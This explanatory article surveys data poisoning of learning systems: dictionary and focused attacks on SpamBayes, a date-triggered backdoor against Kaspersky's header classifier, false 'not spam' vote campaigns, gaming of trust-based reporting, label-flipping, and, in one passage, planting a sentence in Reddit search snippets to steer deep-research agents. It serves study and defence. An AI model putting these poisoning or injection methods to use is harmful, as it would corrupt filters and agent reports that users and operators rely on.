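# Data poisoning through external data: spam filters, recommenders and crowdsourced labels

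## How outsiders come to write a model's training data

Data poisoning means deliberately supplying or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. That attack targeted a program that wrote signatures for spotting computer worms, and an attack on spam filters followed in 2008. In both cases, researchers made up network traffic or mail of a kind an outsider could send without breaking into the system, and the system learned from it.

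### The retraining loop

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as mail into spam and legitimate mail, or files into harmless and malicious. Developers gather examples, called training data, and attach the correct answer, or label, to each one. They then run a training algorithm that adjusts the classifier until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. A spam filter trained this way gets its sorting rule entirely from its examples, so anyone who can add examples can shift the rule. The same is true of a recommender that learns from ratings, or a chatbot that learns from people's votes on its answers.

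Deployed models tend to be retrained repeatedly on data from their users, rather than trained once on data the developers chose, as in a textbook. The operator stores the users' mail, ratings and clicks, gets labels from the cheapest source (often the users themselves), trains a new version on the enlarged collection and replaces the old one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes periodic retraining as typical in spam filtering, intrusion detection and virus detection.

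Operators accept training data from outsiders partly because the data they need keeps changing. Spammers change their wording, so an old filter misses new spam. Listeners move on to songs that did not exist when the recommender last trained. NIST mentions attack detectors for industrial plants, which operators often retrain on data from the running plant because its normal sensor readings drift. Operators also need labels. Somebody has to read a message to say whether it is spam, and a user who presses "report spam" does that work for free. The user also knows better than any hired annotator whether a newsletter was welcome. For matters of taste, there is no outside expert to hire. An operator who wanted to exclude outsiders would have to stop retraining the model or pay for every label.

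The study of poisoning starts from the premise that an attacker can get some of their own data into the training set. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues call this the contamination assumption and defend it for three ways of retraining a filter. If an organisation retrains on all incoming mail, whatever the attacker sends goes in. If staff label the training set by hand, the attack mail still goes in, correctly labelled as spam. If the organisation retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker has to write mail that does its damage and also fools the current filter, which is harder but, they think, may be possible. They also limit the attacker, who chooses the body of each message but not the headers, and whose messages all enter training as spam. They set aside the possibility that someone inspects the training data and removes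 the attack mail.

### What an outsider may control

With both email and malware, an outsider writes the content and someone else decides the label. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* notes that defenders collect malware samples for training from web repositories and honeypots (decoy machines that invite attack), so an adversary can leave samples there. NIST adds that the labels often come from antivirus signatures, which the person submitting the file does not control. When the attacker cannot control the labels and every label is correct, the attack is called clean-label poisoning. It can still do harm. For example, a spam filter that scores words by how often they appear in spam will raise the score of any word an attacker puts into spam, including words that the victim's colleagues use every day.

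In other cases, the outsider controls only the *labels or votes*. For example, a paid annotator labels pictures they did not choose, or a user marks other people's mail as "not spam". Poisoning a model this way is label-only poisoning. NIST's nearest term is label flipping, where the adversary can change only the training labels.

*Behaviour* is a less distinct category because a click or a purchase is both an example and a label. The recommender records who chose what and treats the choice as a sign of liking. Honest and dishonest contributions also look most alike in this category, because a purchase made to mislead a recommender is recorded like any other.

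Finally, an outsider may control a whole *data source*, such as a website that a developer scrapes or a partner's feed of threat reports. The attacker then does not have to compete with honest contributors within that source.

### Where poisoning stops

NIST distinguishes poisoning from evasion by when the attack happens. Poisoning happens during training. It is data poisoning if the adversary controls part of the training data, and model poisoning if the adversary controls the model's parameters directly. Evasion happens after training, when the attacker crafts an input that the finished model gets wrong, without changing the model. An attack that would still work on a model frozen before the attack began is not poisoning. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, because the attacker plants a behaviour during training and then needs a chosen trigger in a later input to set it off.

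Prompt injection also passes the frozen-model test, so it is out of scope. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text through the same channel, so an attacker can hide instructions in that material. When a third party does this through a web page or an email that the model will later read, NIST calls it indirect prompt injection. Many systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model. Researchers call planting false documents in the collection these systems search "knowledge base poisoning", but NIST classifies it as indirect prompt injection.

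The word "poisoning" causes confusion here because it is also used for attacks on the pages a system retrieves to answer a question, as in a recent study from Cornell Tech. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied systems that break a user's question into many web searches and write a report with citations. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems and found that pages anyone can write on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, made up 17–23% of the addresses retrieved. The same few pages kept coming back. In one group of product comparisons, a system called OmniThink fetched the same YouTube video for all 11 questions. An attacker can therefore find a page that recurs across a topic and add a sentence to it, without guessing how users will phrase their questions.

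As an example, the researchers added one sentence about a fictitious restaurant, Sol Azteca, to the end of the search snippet for a Reddit thread on food in Austin. The agent's report then described Sol Azteca as highly recommended and cited the thread. Across their tests, altering a single snippet by as few as 13 words put the planted name in 38–51% of reports, counting only runs in which the search engine returned that snippet. When the agent read the whole thread, of which the planted text made up at most 4%, the name appeared in 30–53% of reports. Discarding all user-written pages stopped the attack but also made the reports worse.

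Those high rates come from an emulation in which the researchers altered search results on their way to the agent and posted nothing on the live web. They could not attack OpenAI's or Google's products that way, so they only analysed the sources those products cited (12.1% of Gemini's citations went to user-written pages). Arab48 overlooked this limit when it reported in July 2026 that such a passage could sway some answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search. It defined "AI poisoning" as putting misleading information into the data a model relies on, which covers both training data and retrieved pages.

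Under the definition used here, the planted comment is not data poisoning, because no model learned from it. Once a moderator deletes the comment, later searches should no longer return it. Retraining would not help, since there is nothing in the model to repair. The same comment becomes poisoning if a developer's crawler later collects it for a training set and its author was hoping for that. Some authors may not care whether a chatbot finds their comment through search or learns from it in training. Moderators of a biohacking forum told 404 Media, for *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, that sellers of peptides and hormone therapy were covertly spamming Reddit to get their posts scraped by chatbots, which could mean either search or training.

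### The attack taxonomy

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley introduced the standard way to sort these attacks, along three axes, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). A fuller journal version, *The security of machine learning*, followed in 2010.

- **Influence.** A causative attack changes the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and works on, or probes, the finished model.
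- **Security violation.** An integrity attack lets bad items through while the system otherwise works. An availability attack makes the system block good items, typically until it is useless.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one item or a small set; an indiscriminate one concerns a broad class. The Berkeley group treats this axis as a continuum.

Huang and colleagues restate the scheme as a game. The defender picks a learning algorithm *H*. The attacker picks two procedures, *A*(train) for tampering with the training data and *A*(eval) for tampering with the data the model is given afterwards. The defender runs *H* on the contaminated training data to get a model *f*, whose predictions are then compared with the true labels on data that has passed through *A*(eval). An exploratory attack does not use *A*(train). A causative attack, the category that corresponds to data poisoning,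 may use both procedures, as backdoor attacks do.

The table places four attacks that Nelson and colleagues and Huang and colleagues describe.

| Attack | Influence | Violation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send spam containing a whole dictionary, so that the filter learns to distrust ordinary words | Causative | Availability | Indiscriminate |
| Send spam full of a rival bidder's name and products, so that the filter blocks the rival's bid | Causative | Availability | Targeted |
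| Add junk traffic along one network route during training, so that the detector later misses a flood there | Causative | Integrity | Targeted |
| Pad a spam message with innocent words to get it into the inbox | Exploratory | Integrity | Depends on the sender's aim |

The messages in the first and last rows could be word for word the same. The padding spammer wants the message to get past the filter today. The dictionary attacker is content for it to land in the spam folder, because the harm comes when the filter trains on it. Huang and colleagues class padding as exploratory, which seems right even if the filter later learns from the padded message and gets worse, because the spammer did not set out to change the filter. A message stuffed with innocent words is therefore evasion or poisoning depending on the sender's aim, so the message alone may not always show which it is.

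NIST's current taxonomy, from March 2025, keeps most of this under other names. It calls causative attacks training-time attacks and exploratory ones deployment-time attacks. It keeps privacy, which Huang and colleagues had added as a third violation, and adds a fourth for generative systems called misuse, where the attacker gets around restrictions the owner placed on the system. NIST also sorts attacks by what the attacker can control and how much they know. Specificity is no longer a separate axis, but it still appears in the names of attack classes, such as "availability poisoning" for indiscriminate damage and "targeted poisoning" for damage to a few chosen items.

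The NIST and Berkeley schemes classify some attacks differently. The Berkeley group calls the blocked bid a targeted availability attack, but NIST would apparently call it an integrity violation, because it counts targeted poisoning as one. NIST also discusses under availability an attack in which someone imitates faulty sensor signals while a plant's detector is retraining, so that real attacks later go unnoticed. On the Berkeley axes, that is clearly an integrity attack. When comparing results across papers, checking which items an attack let through or blocked is more reliable than trusting its label.

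### Fans, customers and protesters

Everyone in the table is clearly up to no good. Plenty of campaigns are harder to judge.

Suppose a singer's fans agree to put her new song in their playlists next to established hits, hoping that a streaming service's recommender will offer it to strangers. The accounts and playlists are real, but the fans have deliberately supplied training data to influence what the model recommends to other people, which is poisoning on a plain reading of the definition. The obvious objection is that this makes the definition too broad, because a listener who presses "not for me" is also supplying data to make a model behave as they want.

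NIST's account of integrity violations, in which an attacker forces a system to perform badly against its *intended* objectives, helps distinguish the "not for me" button from the fans' playlists. The button exists so that listeners can steer their own recommendations, so pressing it serves the objective. Playlists are useful to a recommender because they record what people like to hear together, and the fans' playlists record something else. The campaign is therefore poisoning, though mild and perhaps forgivable. This verdict is less certain than the ones about mail because it depends on what the operator intends the system to do, which operators may never have spelled out.

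Suppose a few thousand real customers, angry about a game's new pricing, all leave one-star reviews to hurt the publisher and warn other buyers. If the shop's recommender trains on star ratings, its behaviour will change, but only as a side effect, so the campaign is not poisoning. The average score on the game's page also changes, but an average is not a trained model. If the organisers instead ask everyone to leave one star so that the shop stops recommending the game, the campaign is poisoning, even though the accounts and ratings are the same.

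Whether a contribution counts as a poisoning attack therefore depends on the contributor's intent, not on false identity or effect. Attackers often use Sybil accounts, which are many accounts run by one party to look like independent contributors. These let one person do what the fans need a crowd to do, but the fans don't use any false accounts. Effect is also a poor criterion, because an attack that fails is still an attack, and a bored annotator who mislabels half a batch isn't attacking anyone but may do more damage than an attacker.

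Intent does not show up in the data, so the two review campaigns could leave identical records. An operator choosing training data can hardly ask why people left their ratings. It is better off deciding whether the model should learn from ratings like these, whoever sent them.

Some protesters openly announce that they intend to poison training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement that wants to make future models less useful by feeding them bad material. Some supporters want to flood the internet with misleading AI-generated text, and others talk of uploading corrupted information for crawlers to find. In the terms above, this is an attempted availability attack. It would be one even though a company took the protesters' work without asking, which may matter a good deal to who is in the right.

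Some artists use a tool called Nightshade to alter their images almost invisibly before posting them. Whether this counts as poisoning is less clear, and depends on the artist's aim. An artist who hopes the picture will make the model worse is poisoning, but one who only wants the model to learn nothing from it is doing something closer to withholding the picture. TechRadar reports no measurements of what any of this has achieved, and points out that AI companies filter and review their data before training. It expects more danger for systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often learn from narrower data with fewer checks.

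## Spam filters: poisoning through mail and through false votes

Spam filters train on the mail that strangers send and on the votes that users cast by pressing "report spam" or "not spam". An attacker who can only send mail is limited to clean-label poisoning, while one who controls some user accounts can also supply false labels. With mail alone, an attacker can fairly easily make a filter block messages that people want. Getting spam into the inbox is harder, but false votes make it easier.

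### How SpamBayes scores a word

Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. They chose it partly because it relies on machine learning alone. BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin use much the same algorithm, though SpamAssassin combines it with other checks.

SpamBayes breaks each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and scores each one from 0 (seen only in legitimate mail, or "ham") to 1 (seen only in spam). The raw score of a word *w* is

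P(*w*) = *H* · *S*(*w*) / [*H* · *S*(*w*) + *S* · *H*(*w*)]

where *S* and *H* are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and *S*(*w*) and *H*(*w*) are the numbers of each that contain the word. Put more simply, the score is the share of spam containing the word, divided by that share plus the share of ham containing it. Repeating a word within a message changes nothing.

Suppose an office trains its filter on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and has a project called Heron. The name appears in 10 ham messages (0.2%) and in no spam, so its raw score is 0. An attacker then sends 101 messages that each contain an entire English dictionary, and the office correctly labels them as spam and trains the filter on them. Now 101 of 5,101 spam messages (1.98%) contain "heron", and the word's score is 1.98 / (1.98 + 0.2), or about 0.91. The score of a common word such as "meeting"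 changes much less.

| Word | Ham messages with it | Spam messages with it | Raw score before | Raw score after 101 attack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heron" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| "Meeting" | 500 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| A dictionary word new to the office | 0 | 0 | None | 1 |

Rare words are the most vulnerable because the filter has little untainted training data on them. In this example, a dictionary word ends up with a score above one half if it appears in no real spam and in fewer than 99 of the 5,000 ham messages. Most of an office's vocabulary meets both conditions, including the names and technical terms that best distinguish its real mail from spam.

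SpamBayes has some protection against thin evidence. It pulls each raw score towards a prior guess *x*:

f(*w*) = [*s* / (*s* + N(*w*))] · *x* + [N(*w*) / (*s* + N(*w*))] · P(*w*)

Here N(*w*) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and *s* sets the weight of the prior. Smoothing should help with rare words, but the attacker's messages also count towards N(*w*), so "heron" is no longer rare after the attack. With illustrative values of *x* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, its smoothed score still rises from 0.05 to 0.90. The score of the dictionary word that nobody at the office had used rises from a neutral 0.5 to above 0.99.

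To judge a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens with scores furthest from 0.5, leaving out any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them using Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent statistical tests:

I = (1 + *A* − *B*) / 2, where *A* = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ log f(*w*))

The function χ² is the cumulative chi-square distribution with twice as many degrees of freedom as there are tokens, and *B* is *A* with f(*w*) replaced by 1 − f(*w*). High word scores push *A* towards 1 and *B* towards 0. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 is ham, one scoring above 0.9 is spam, and anything in between is "unsure". The attack turned "heron" from strong evidence that a message was legitimate into strong evidence of spam. "Meeting" still counts in the message's favour, but less than before.

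### The dictionary attack

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best by sending a message that contains every possible token. Nelson and colleagues derive this from two properties of the filter. Adding a word to an attack message does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Each extra word can therefore only help the attacker. In practice, the attacker can approximate the ideal message with a dictionary.

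They tested this on the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of 92,189 messages built around mail from the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 of these messages, half of them spam. One attack used a dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. This shorter list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set, the Usenet attack made the filter misclassify 36% of ham. In a simulation of the ideal attack, the filter soon classified all ham as spam.

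Nelson and colleagues conclude that 1% is enough to make SpamBayes unusable. This is a judgement about what users would put up with, but it seems right, because someone who has to search the spam and "unsure" folders for a third of their real mail gains nothing from the filter.

The 1% figure makes the attack sound smaller than it was, as Nelson and colleagues point out. At 204 attack messages, or 2% of the total, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, and the dictionary attack 7 times as many. Counted in tokens, the attacker had written over 85% of the training data. SpamBayes counts the messages that contain a word, so the number of messages is the right measure for explaining why the attack works. Size matters more for whether anyone would notice, since a message with 90,000 different words is unusual. Nelson and colleagues argue that the number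 of messages is more visible and that attackers could adapt to checks on message size, but they did not test that adaptation.

A dictionary attack raises the scores of ham and spam alike, so one possible defense is to move the thresholds. Nelson and colleagues tried this by resetting the thresholds from the training data. The filter then never classified ham as spam, but when attack mail made up only 1% of the training set, it put almost all the spam in "unsure", so the user would still have had to sort the mail by hand.

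### Blocking one expected message

A contractor who only wants a rival's bid to disappear can send spam aimed at that one message, without using a whole dictionary. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack. It leaves the rest of the victim's mail alone, but the attacker needs some idea of what the bid will say. Bids may follow a template, which makes this easier to guess.

The test of this attack used 20 ham messages as targets and started each time from a clean inbox of 5,000 messages. The simulated attacker guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability. With 30% of the words guessed, 300 attack messages changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. (The paper gives 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, but they are 6% of 5,000.) With half the words guessed and 100 attack messages, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. A well-informed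 attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 targets. Partial guesses work because the attack raises the scores of the words it includes much more than it lowers the scores of the words it misses.

A focused attack is also harder to screen for than a dictionary attack. The Reject On Negative Impact test drops training messages that make the filter worse at classifying known mail. It caught every dictionary attack message but could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam.

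Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz, in *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, applied the idea to online elections. The voting system Helios emails voters their voting credentials and does nothing if someone doesn't vote. An attacker could send a voter spam that resembles this email until the voter's filter blocks the real one, and the missing vote would look like an ordinary abstention. The researchers tested the attack on BogoFilter in a closed setting, not in a real election.

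The same approach works on at least one filter very different from SpamBayes. The security company Kaspersky uses a neural network called DeepQuarantine to hold suspicious mail for a second scan. The network's only input is technical headers, such as the message's ID and the name of the program that sent it, and its training labels come from the company's main spam engine. An attacker can therefore send blatant spam with headers that copy a rival firm's style. The engine correctly labels the message as spam, so this is clean-label poisoning, like the dictionary attack. Because the network doesn't receive the body, it learns to associate the rival's headers with spam.

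Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how Kaspersky's researchers simulated the attack on their own system by adding poisoned headers to its training data. Once poison made up more than 5% of the data, the network tended strongly to quarantine the victim firm's mail. The usual accuracy figures barely changed, so the company could have released the poisoned model. But for a model trained on 100 million messages, the attacker would have to send more than 5 million, which Securelist expects monitoring to detect.

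Adding a date to the attack greatly reduced the amount of poisoned data it needed. Some mail programs put a timestamp in the message ID, so the researchers gave their poisoned headers the date on which the new model was due for release. Poisoning 0.1% of the data was then enough to make the model misclassify the victim's mail on that day. The date acts as a backdoor trigger, which the victim's own mail program adds when the day comes. As with rare words, the attack probably needs so little data because legitimate mail in the training set does not yet contain that date. An attacker is unlikely to know the release date, so the researchers also tried a date a year later, but they found no effect from that version in their tests.

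### The dispute over Bayesian poisoning

SpamBayes is a Bayesian filter, meaning that it uses past mail to estimate how likely a message with given words is to be spam. For several years, the industry disagreed about whether anyone could poison such filters. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that opinions followed commercial interests. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed that it had little or no effect.

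Paul Graham, who had popularised Bayesian filtering, had a better argument for scepticism. To get spam past a filter, a spammer would have to include words that are especially common in the recipient's real mail, such as the names of friends or terms from work. These words differ for each person, and the spammer has no way to learn them.

The word "poisoning" was used for two different attacks. Graham-Cumming separated them into type I, which is meant to get spam delivered, and type II, which is meant to make the filter block legitimate mail by teaching it to treat innocent words as suspicious. Most of the type I attacks he reviewed padded spam with extra words, which is evasion rather than data poisoning.

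Padding spam with extra words had mixed results. In Graham-Cumming's test, only 0.04% of spam padded with random words got through. Wittel and Wu found that adding 50 common English words was enough to get a message past SpamBayes, but not past another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that their test messages had unrealistically few headers. Lowd and Meek found that random or common words did not get spam past a simple Bayesian filter, but words typical of legitimate mail did. They also found that retraining the filter stopped all of their attacks, even when the new training data contained the padded spam.

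This last result only seems to contradict Nelson and colleagues, who see retraining on attack mail as the whole problem, because the two studies measured different effects of retraining. Retraining on padded spam teaches the filter to treat the padding words as signs of spam, so the padding stops working, but legitimate mail containing those words also becomes more likely to be marked as spam. Stern, Mason and Shepherd had already measured this second effect in 2004 by adding common English words to training and test spam. The share of messages marked as spam that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

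Graham-Cumming then tried to get spam delivered using mail alone. He sent his filter spam messages that each contained a single made-up eight-letter word. Each message diluted the filter's record of spam and so lowered the probability attached to every real spam word. The attack barely worked, since he had to send 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. The filter also became slightly better at recognising ham. He concluded that Bayesian poisoning is "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

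Two years later, Nelson and colleagues showed that this was too optimistic about type II attacks. Graham's argument does not rule them out either, because a spammer who wants to look innocent has to know which words are innocent for this recipient, but an attacker who wants to block the recipient's mail can send all the words. The 2008 experiments showed that blocking attacks work against a popular filter with a modest number of messages. They did not overturn Graham-Cumming's verdict on sneaking spam through by mail alone. They were also laboratory tests, so they give little evidence of how often anyone has tried a dictionary attack on a live filter.

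Spammers may make little money from a dictionary attack. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million a year worldwide. That income depends on people seeing the spam. A dictionary attack pays off only if victims give up on their filters altogether, and spammers have a more direct way to get their mail seen.

### False "not spam" votes

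Nelson and colleagues noted that an attacker who could get mail labelled as ham might do more, including placing spam in the inbox, but their experiments excluded this case. A "not spam" vote can get mail labelled as ham. In the earlier example of the office filter, a product name that appears in 50 spam messages and no ham has a raw score of 1. If 101 new messages advertising the product are labelled as ham and the filter trains on them, the score drops to 0.34.

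Large webmail services also use votes in other ways. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, is an early account of how Google did this. Gmail kept running counts of spam and legitimate mail from each source, such as an internet address or a domain, and turned them into a reputation score. The counts came partly from automatic classification and partly from users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Gmail sent mail from sources with a very low reputation straight to the spam folder. It also used the clicks to learn new filtering rules.

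Honest "not spam" votes are scarce, which helps an attacker. Taylor and colleagues observed that many users rarely look in their spam folder, so they never report the mistakes there. Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, used a sample from a large email provider that contained about 1.5 million "this is spam" reports a day and only 30,000 "this is not spam" reports. An attacker who added 30,000 false votes a day to that sample would have cast half of the "not spam" votes in it. The attacker can also aim all of their votes at one campaign, while the honest votes are spread over everyone's misfiled mail.

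In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and described what they called vote gaming. Spammers used bots to take over large numbers of webmail accounts, then had those accounts vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The votes protected the reputation of the sending addresses, which let those addresses keep sending for longer. If the spammer behind the voting accounts also sent the mail, as seems likely, this goes beyond label-only poisoning.

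Providers' existing methods for finding hijacked accounts grouped accounts by how they sent spam. An account that a bot uses only for voting may send nothing at all, which is presumably why these methods missed so many. Ramachandran and colleagues looked for groups of accounts in the votes instead. Ramachandran's dissertation from the same year, *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (2011), said grouping should work because a bot cannot act independently of the other bots in its network. An attacker can make each account look like an ordinary user, but needs many of them to vote for the same senders.

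The new method flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%, and was nearly ten times as effective as the older methods. The 1.1 million accounts are suspected hijackings, not confirmed ones. If the false positive rate is the share of honest accounts that the method wrongly flags, a provider with 100 million honest users would flag about 170,000 of them. That may be acceptable if the provider only ignores their votes, but not if it locks their accounts.

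In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter in the same way, by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large campaigns of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein recommended limiting how much any one user can contribute and testing each new classifier before launch.

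Bursztein does not say whether any of these attempts got more spam delivered or how many accounts took part. Gmail combined several classifiers with its reputation system, so a campaign that skewed one component might not have changed the final verdict. His account is still better evidence of what spammers do than any simulation, because it is a provider's description of attacks on its own live system. It dates from 2018, so it does not show how common such campaigns are now.

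### False complaints

Someone who wants to hurt a company can also report its newsletters as spam, hoping that the provider starts blocking them. Bursztein calls this "feedback weaponization" and lists competition, revenge and covering one's tracks among the motives. He shows a post from a black-market forum about using Google to take out a competitor.

People cast false votes outside email as well. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores. Whether or not that was data poisoning, it shows why Bursztein advises designers of complaint buttons never to let complaints trigger a penalty directly, without checking that they are authentic and combining them with other evidence.

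Personal mail is fairly safe from false complaints in systems that act on many reports of nearly identical messages. Zheleva and colleagues point out that to get a private letter blocked, an attacker would have to receive and report the same letter or a very similar one. Newsletters and mailing lists are more exposed because anyone can subscribe from many accounts.

Such mail also attracts many honest complaints, because people sign up for offers, lose interest and press "report spam" instead of unsubscribing. Hotmail estimated in 2012 that this borderline mail caused 75% of its spam complaints, according to the study *Shades of Gray*. A burst of complaints about a shop's newsletter could therefore come from a rival or from customers tired of hearing from the shop, and the provider sees the same clicks either way.

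Requiring more complaints before acting against a mail source protects legitimate senders from a few malicious clicks, but it also protects spammers. In 2009, a member of a mailing list for network operators suggested that mail systems take no action against a source until at least two people had complained about it. Ramasubramanian (2009), in *Yahoo and their mail filters*, replied that "horizontally scaling" spammers can and will game this rule, presumably by spreading their mail over so many sources that few receive a second complaint.

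### Earning trust and then spending it

Many providers would rather act on a few reliable reports than wait for thousands of unreliable ones, because a spam campaign reaches more people every hour they wait. One way to do this is to weight each report by the reporter's reputation. *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam*, a document from Cloudmark, which sells such a system, says the system filters mail for about 180 million people and aims to decide from the first few reports. The system's inner workings are mostly unpublished, but Zheleva and colleagues designed a similar one and described its rules in full.

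In their system, every user has a trust score *T* between 0 and 1, starting at 0. A user who is among the first to report something that the community goes on to recognise as spam gains trust:

*T* becomes *T* + α(1 − *T*)

A user who votes "not spam" on something the community has recognised as spam loses it:

*T* becomes *T* − β*T*

The system rewards a user at most once per period, such as a day, but punishes every wrong "not spam" vote. With a small α and a large β, users gain trust slowly and lose it quickly. The system counts only users above a trust threshold. When the trust scores of those who reported a message add up to more than a second threshold, the system treats that message and all near-copies as spam.

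On real reports, the benefits were modest but useful. When a single trusted report was enough to count, a group of 34,803 trusted users reported 43.8% of the spam campaigns that had got past the provider's existing filter. They sent 92% of their reports within a day of receiving the spam, compared with 83.5% for everyone else. Requiring several trusted reports made coverage drop sharply, but the fewer reports the provider requires, the fewer accounts an attacker needs.

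An attacker can follow the rules long enough to build up trust, then exploit it. Zheleva and colleagues calculate that an account that earns a reward every day needs at least log(1 − trust threshold) / log(1 − α) days to become trusted. That is one day with the settings they used on real reports (α = 0.3 and a trust threshold of 0.3), and 22 days with the stricter settings from their simulated attacks (α = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9).

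The number of accounts an attacker needs is the spam threshold divided by the trust threshold. In the tests on real reports, the spam threshold was 0.2% of the number of trusted users, or about 70 for a group of 34,803. An attacker would therefore have needed about 230 newly trusted accounts to get a message treated as spam. With the stricter trust threshold and the same spam threshold, each account would take longer to build but carry more weight, so fewer than 80 would be enough. Neither number is much of an obstacle, given the 1.1 million suspect accounts in the vote gaming study.

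Earning the rewards is harder than it looks from these figures. In the tests, only the first person to report each spam message got a reward, and building 78 accounts over 22 days would take about 1,700 first reports. The sample contained about 800 clearly identified spam campaigns a day, and the attacker would be racing thousands of honest users to report each one. A spammer could get around this by sending throwaway spam and reporting it first. Zheleva and colleagues saw this problem and suggested rewarding a random selection of early reporters instead. This makes the trick less efficient, but the spammer can still fill the pool of early reporters with their own accounts.

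The researchers also simulated attackers, because nobody seemed to be gaming the system in the real reports. They made 15% of 1,000 users malicious. These users sent half of each day's reports, and each of their reports had a 70% chance of being a false "not spam" vote and a 30% chance of being a true spam report. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the trusted group contained no malicious users but also excluded 22% of honest users. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, it included every honest user, but 14% of its members were malicious.

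Strict settings worked less well against attackers who usually told the truth. As malicious users became more likely to report correctly, more of them joined the trusted group, even with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9. They stayed below 20% of that group as long as they held a small share of all accounts. Zheleva and colleagues find this reassuring, and it is reassuring for attackers who lie at a steady rate. A patient attacker would do better to report honestly for three weeks and then cast false votes from every account on the same day. A β of 0.9 would cut each account's trust from 0.9 to 0.09, but only after its vote had counted. The account would then need another 21 days of rewards to recover, so the attacker would want several batches to use in turn.

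Trusted accounts can also do harm if they stop reporting spam. If many of them stop, the remaining trusted users may be too few to reach the spam threshold. This is especially likely where the threshold is a percentage of the trusted group, as it was in the tests on real reports, because the idle accounts still count towards the total.

False spam reports carry even less risk for an attacker, because the rules punish only false "not spam" votes. Someone who reports everything as spam, including a rival's newsletter, may never lose any trust. Zheleva and colleagues considered such a user mostly a nuisance, reasoning that spammers want to get spam delivered and reporting everything doesn't help with that. They suggest that operators could lower the trust of people who report mail that looks legitimate. Without that step, an attacker who wants to block someone else's mailing list could use the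 same trusted accounts repeatedly.

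## Label-only poisoning: what false labels can do by themselves

A label-only attacker, such as a paid annotator who deliberately mislabels a company's own photographs, can do harm even though every photograph in the training set is genuine. A few false labels on well-chosen items can move a classifier's decision boundary or even plant a backdoor whose trigger appears nowhere in the training data.

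### False labels, false content and honest mistakes

A survey of image classifiers, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), divides most backdoor attacks into two families. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker changes both the image and its label, for example by stamping a small patch on pictures of trucks and relabelling them as deer. The model then learns to classify images with the patch as deer. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes the image but keeps its correct label. Label-only poisoning is the reverse of a clean-label attack, because the attacker changes the label and leaves the image as it was.

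These attacks leave different evidence. Someone checking a dirty-label example might notice the patch or the wrong label. Correct labels make poison harder to audit, as *Checkerboard* (2026) points out, but they also make the attacker's job harder. A deer with a patch on it already looks like a deer, so the model can get the label right without learning anything about the patch. With label-only poisoning, the only evidence is a mismatch between a picture and its label, and most large datasets already contain many mismatches.

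Honest mistakes usually follow a different pattern from an attacker's false labels. A tired annotator mislabels hard cases in both directions, so the errors partly cancel out. An attacker's errors all go in the same direction, but an annotator who has misread the instructions may also make errors in one direction.

### Why placement matters more than quantity

Suppose a mail provider has 1,000 messages with suspicion scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and everything above 0.5 is spam. A simple learner tries every threshold and keeps the one that matches the most labels. With correct labels, it picks 0.5.

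Suppose an attacker wants spam that scores between 0.5 and 0.6 to get through. That interval contains 100 messages, all labelled as spam. The attacker changes the labels of the 51 with the highest scores to "not spam". A threshold of 0.5 now produces 51 mismatches with the labels in that interval, while a threshold of 0.6 produces only 49, from the unchanged labels. The learner therefore moves to 0.6 and lets all 100 messages through.

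| Labels changed | Disagreements at 0.5 | Disagreements at 0.6 | Threshold chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 51 at random | 51 | About 141 | Close to 0.5 |
| The 51 just above 0.5 | 51 | 49 | About 0.55 |
| The 51 just below 0.6 | 51 | 49 | 0.6 |

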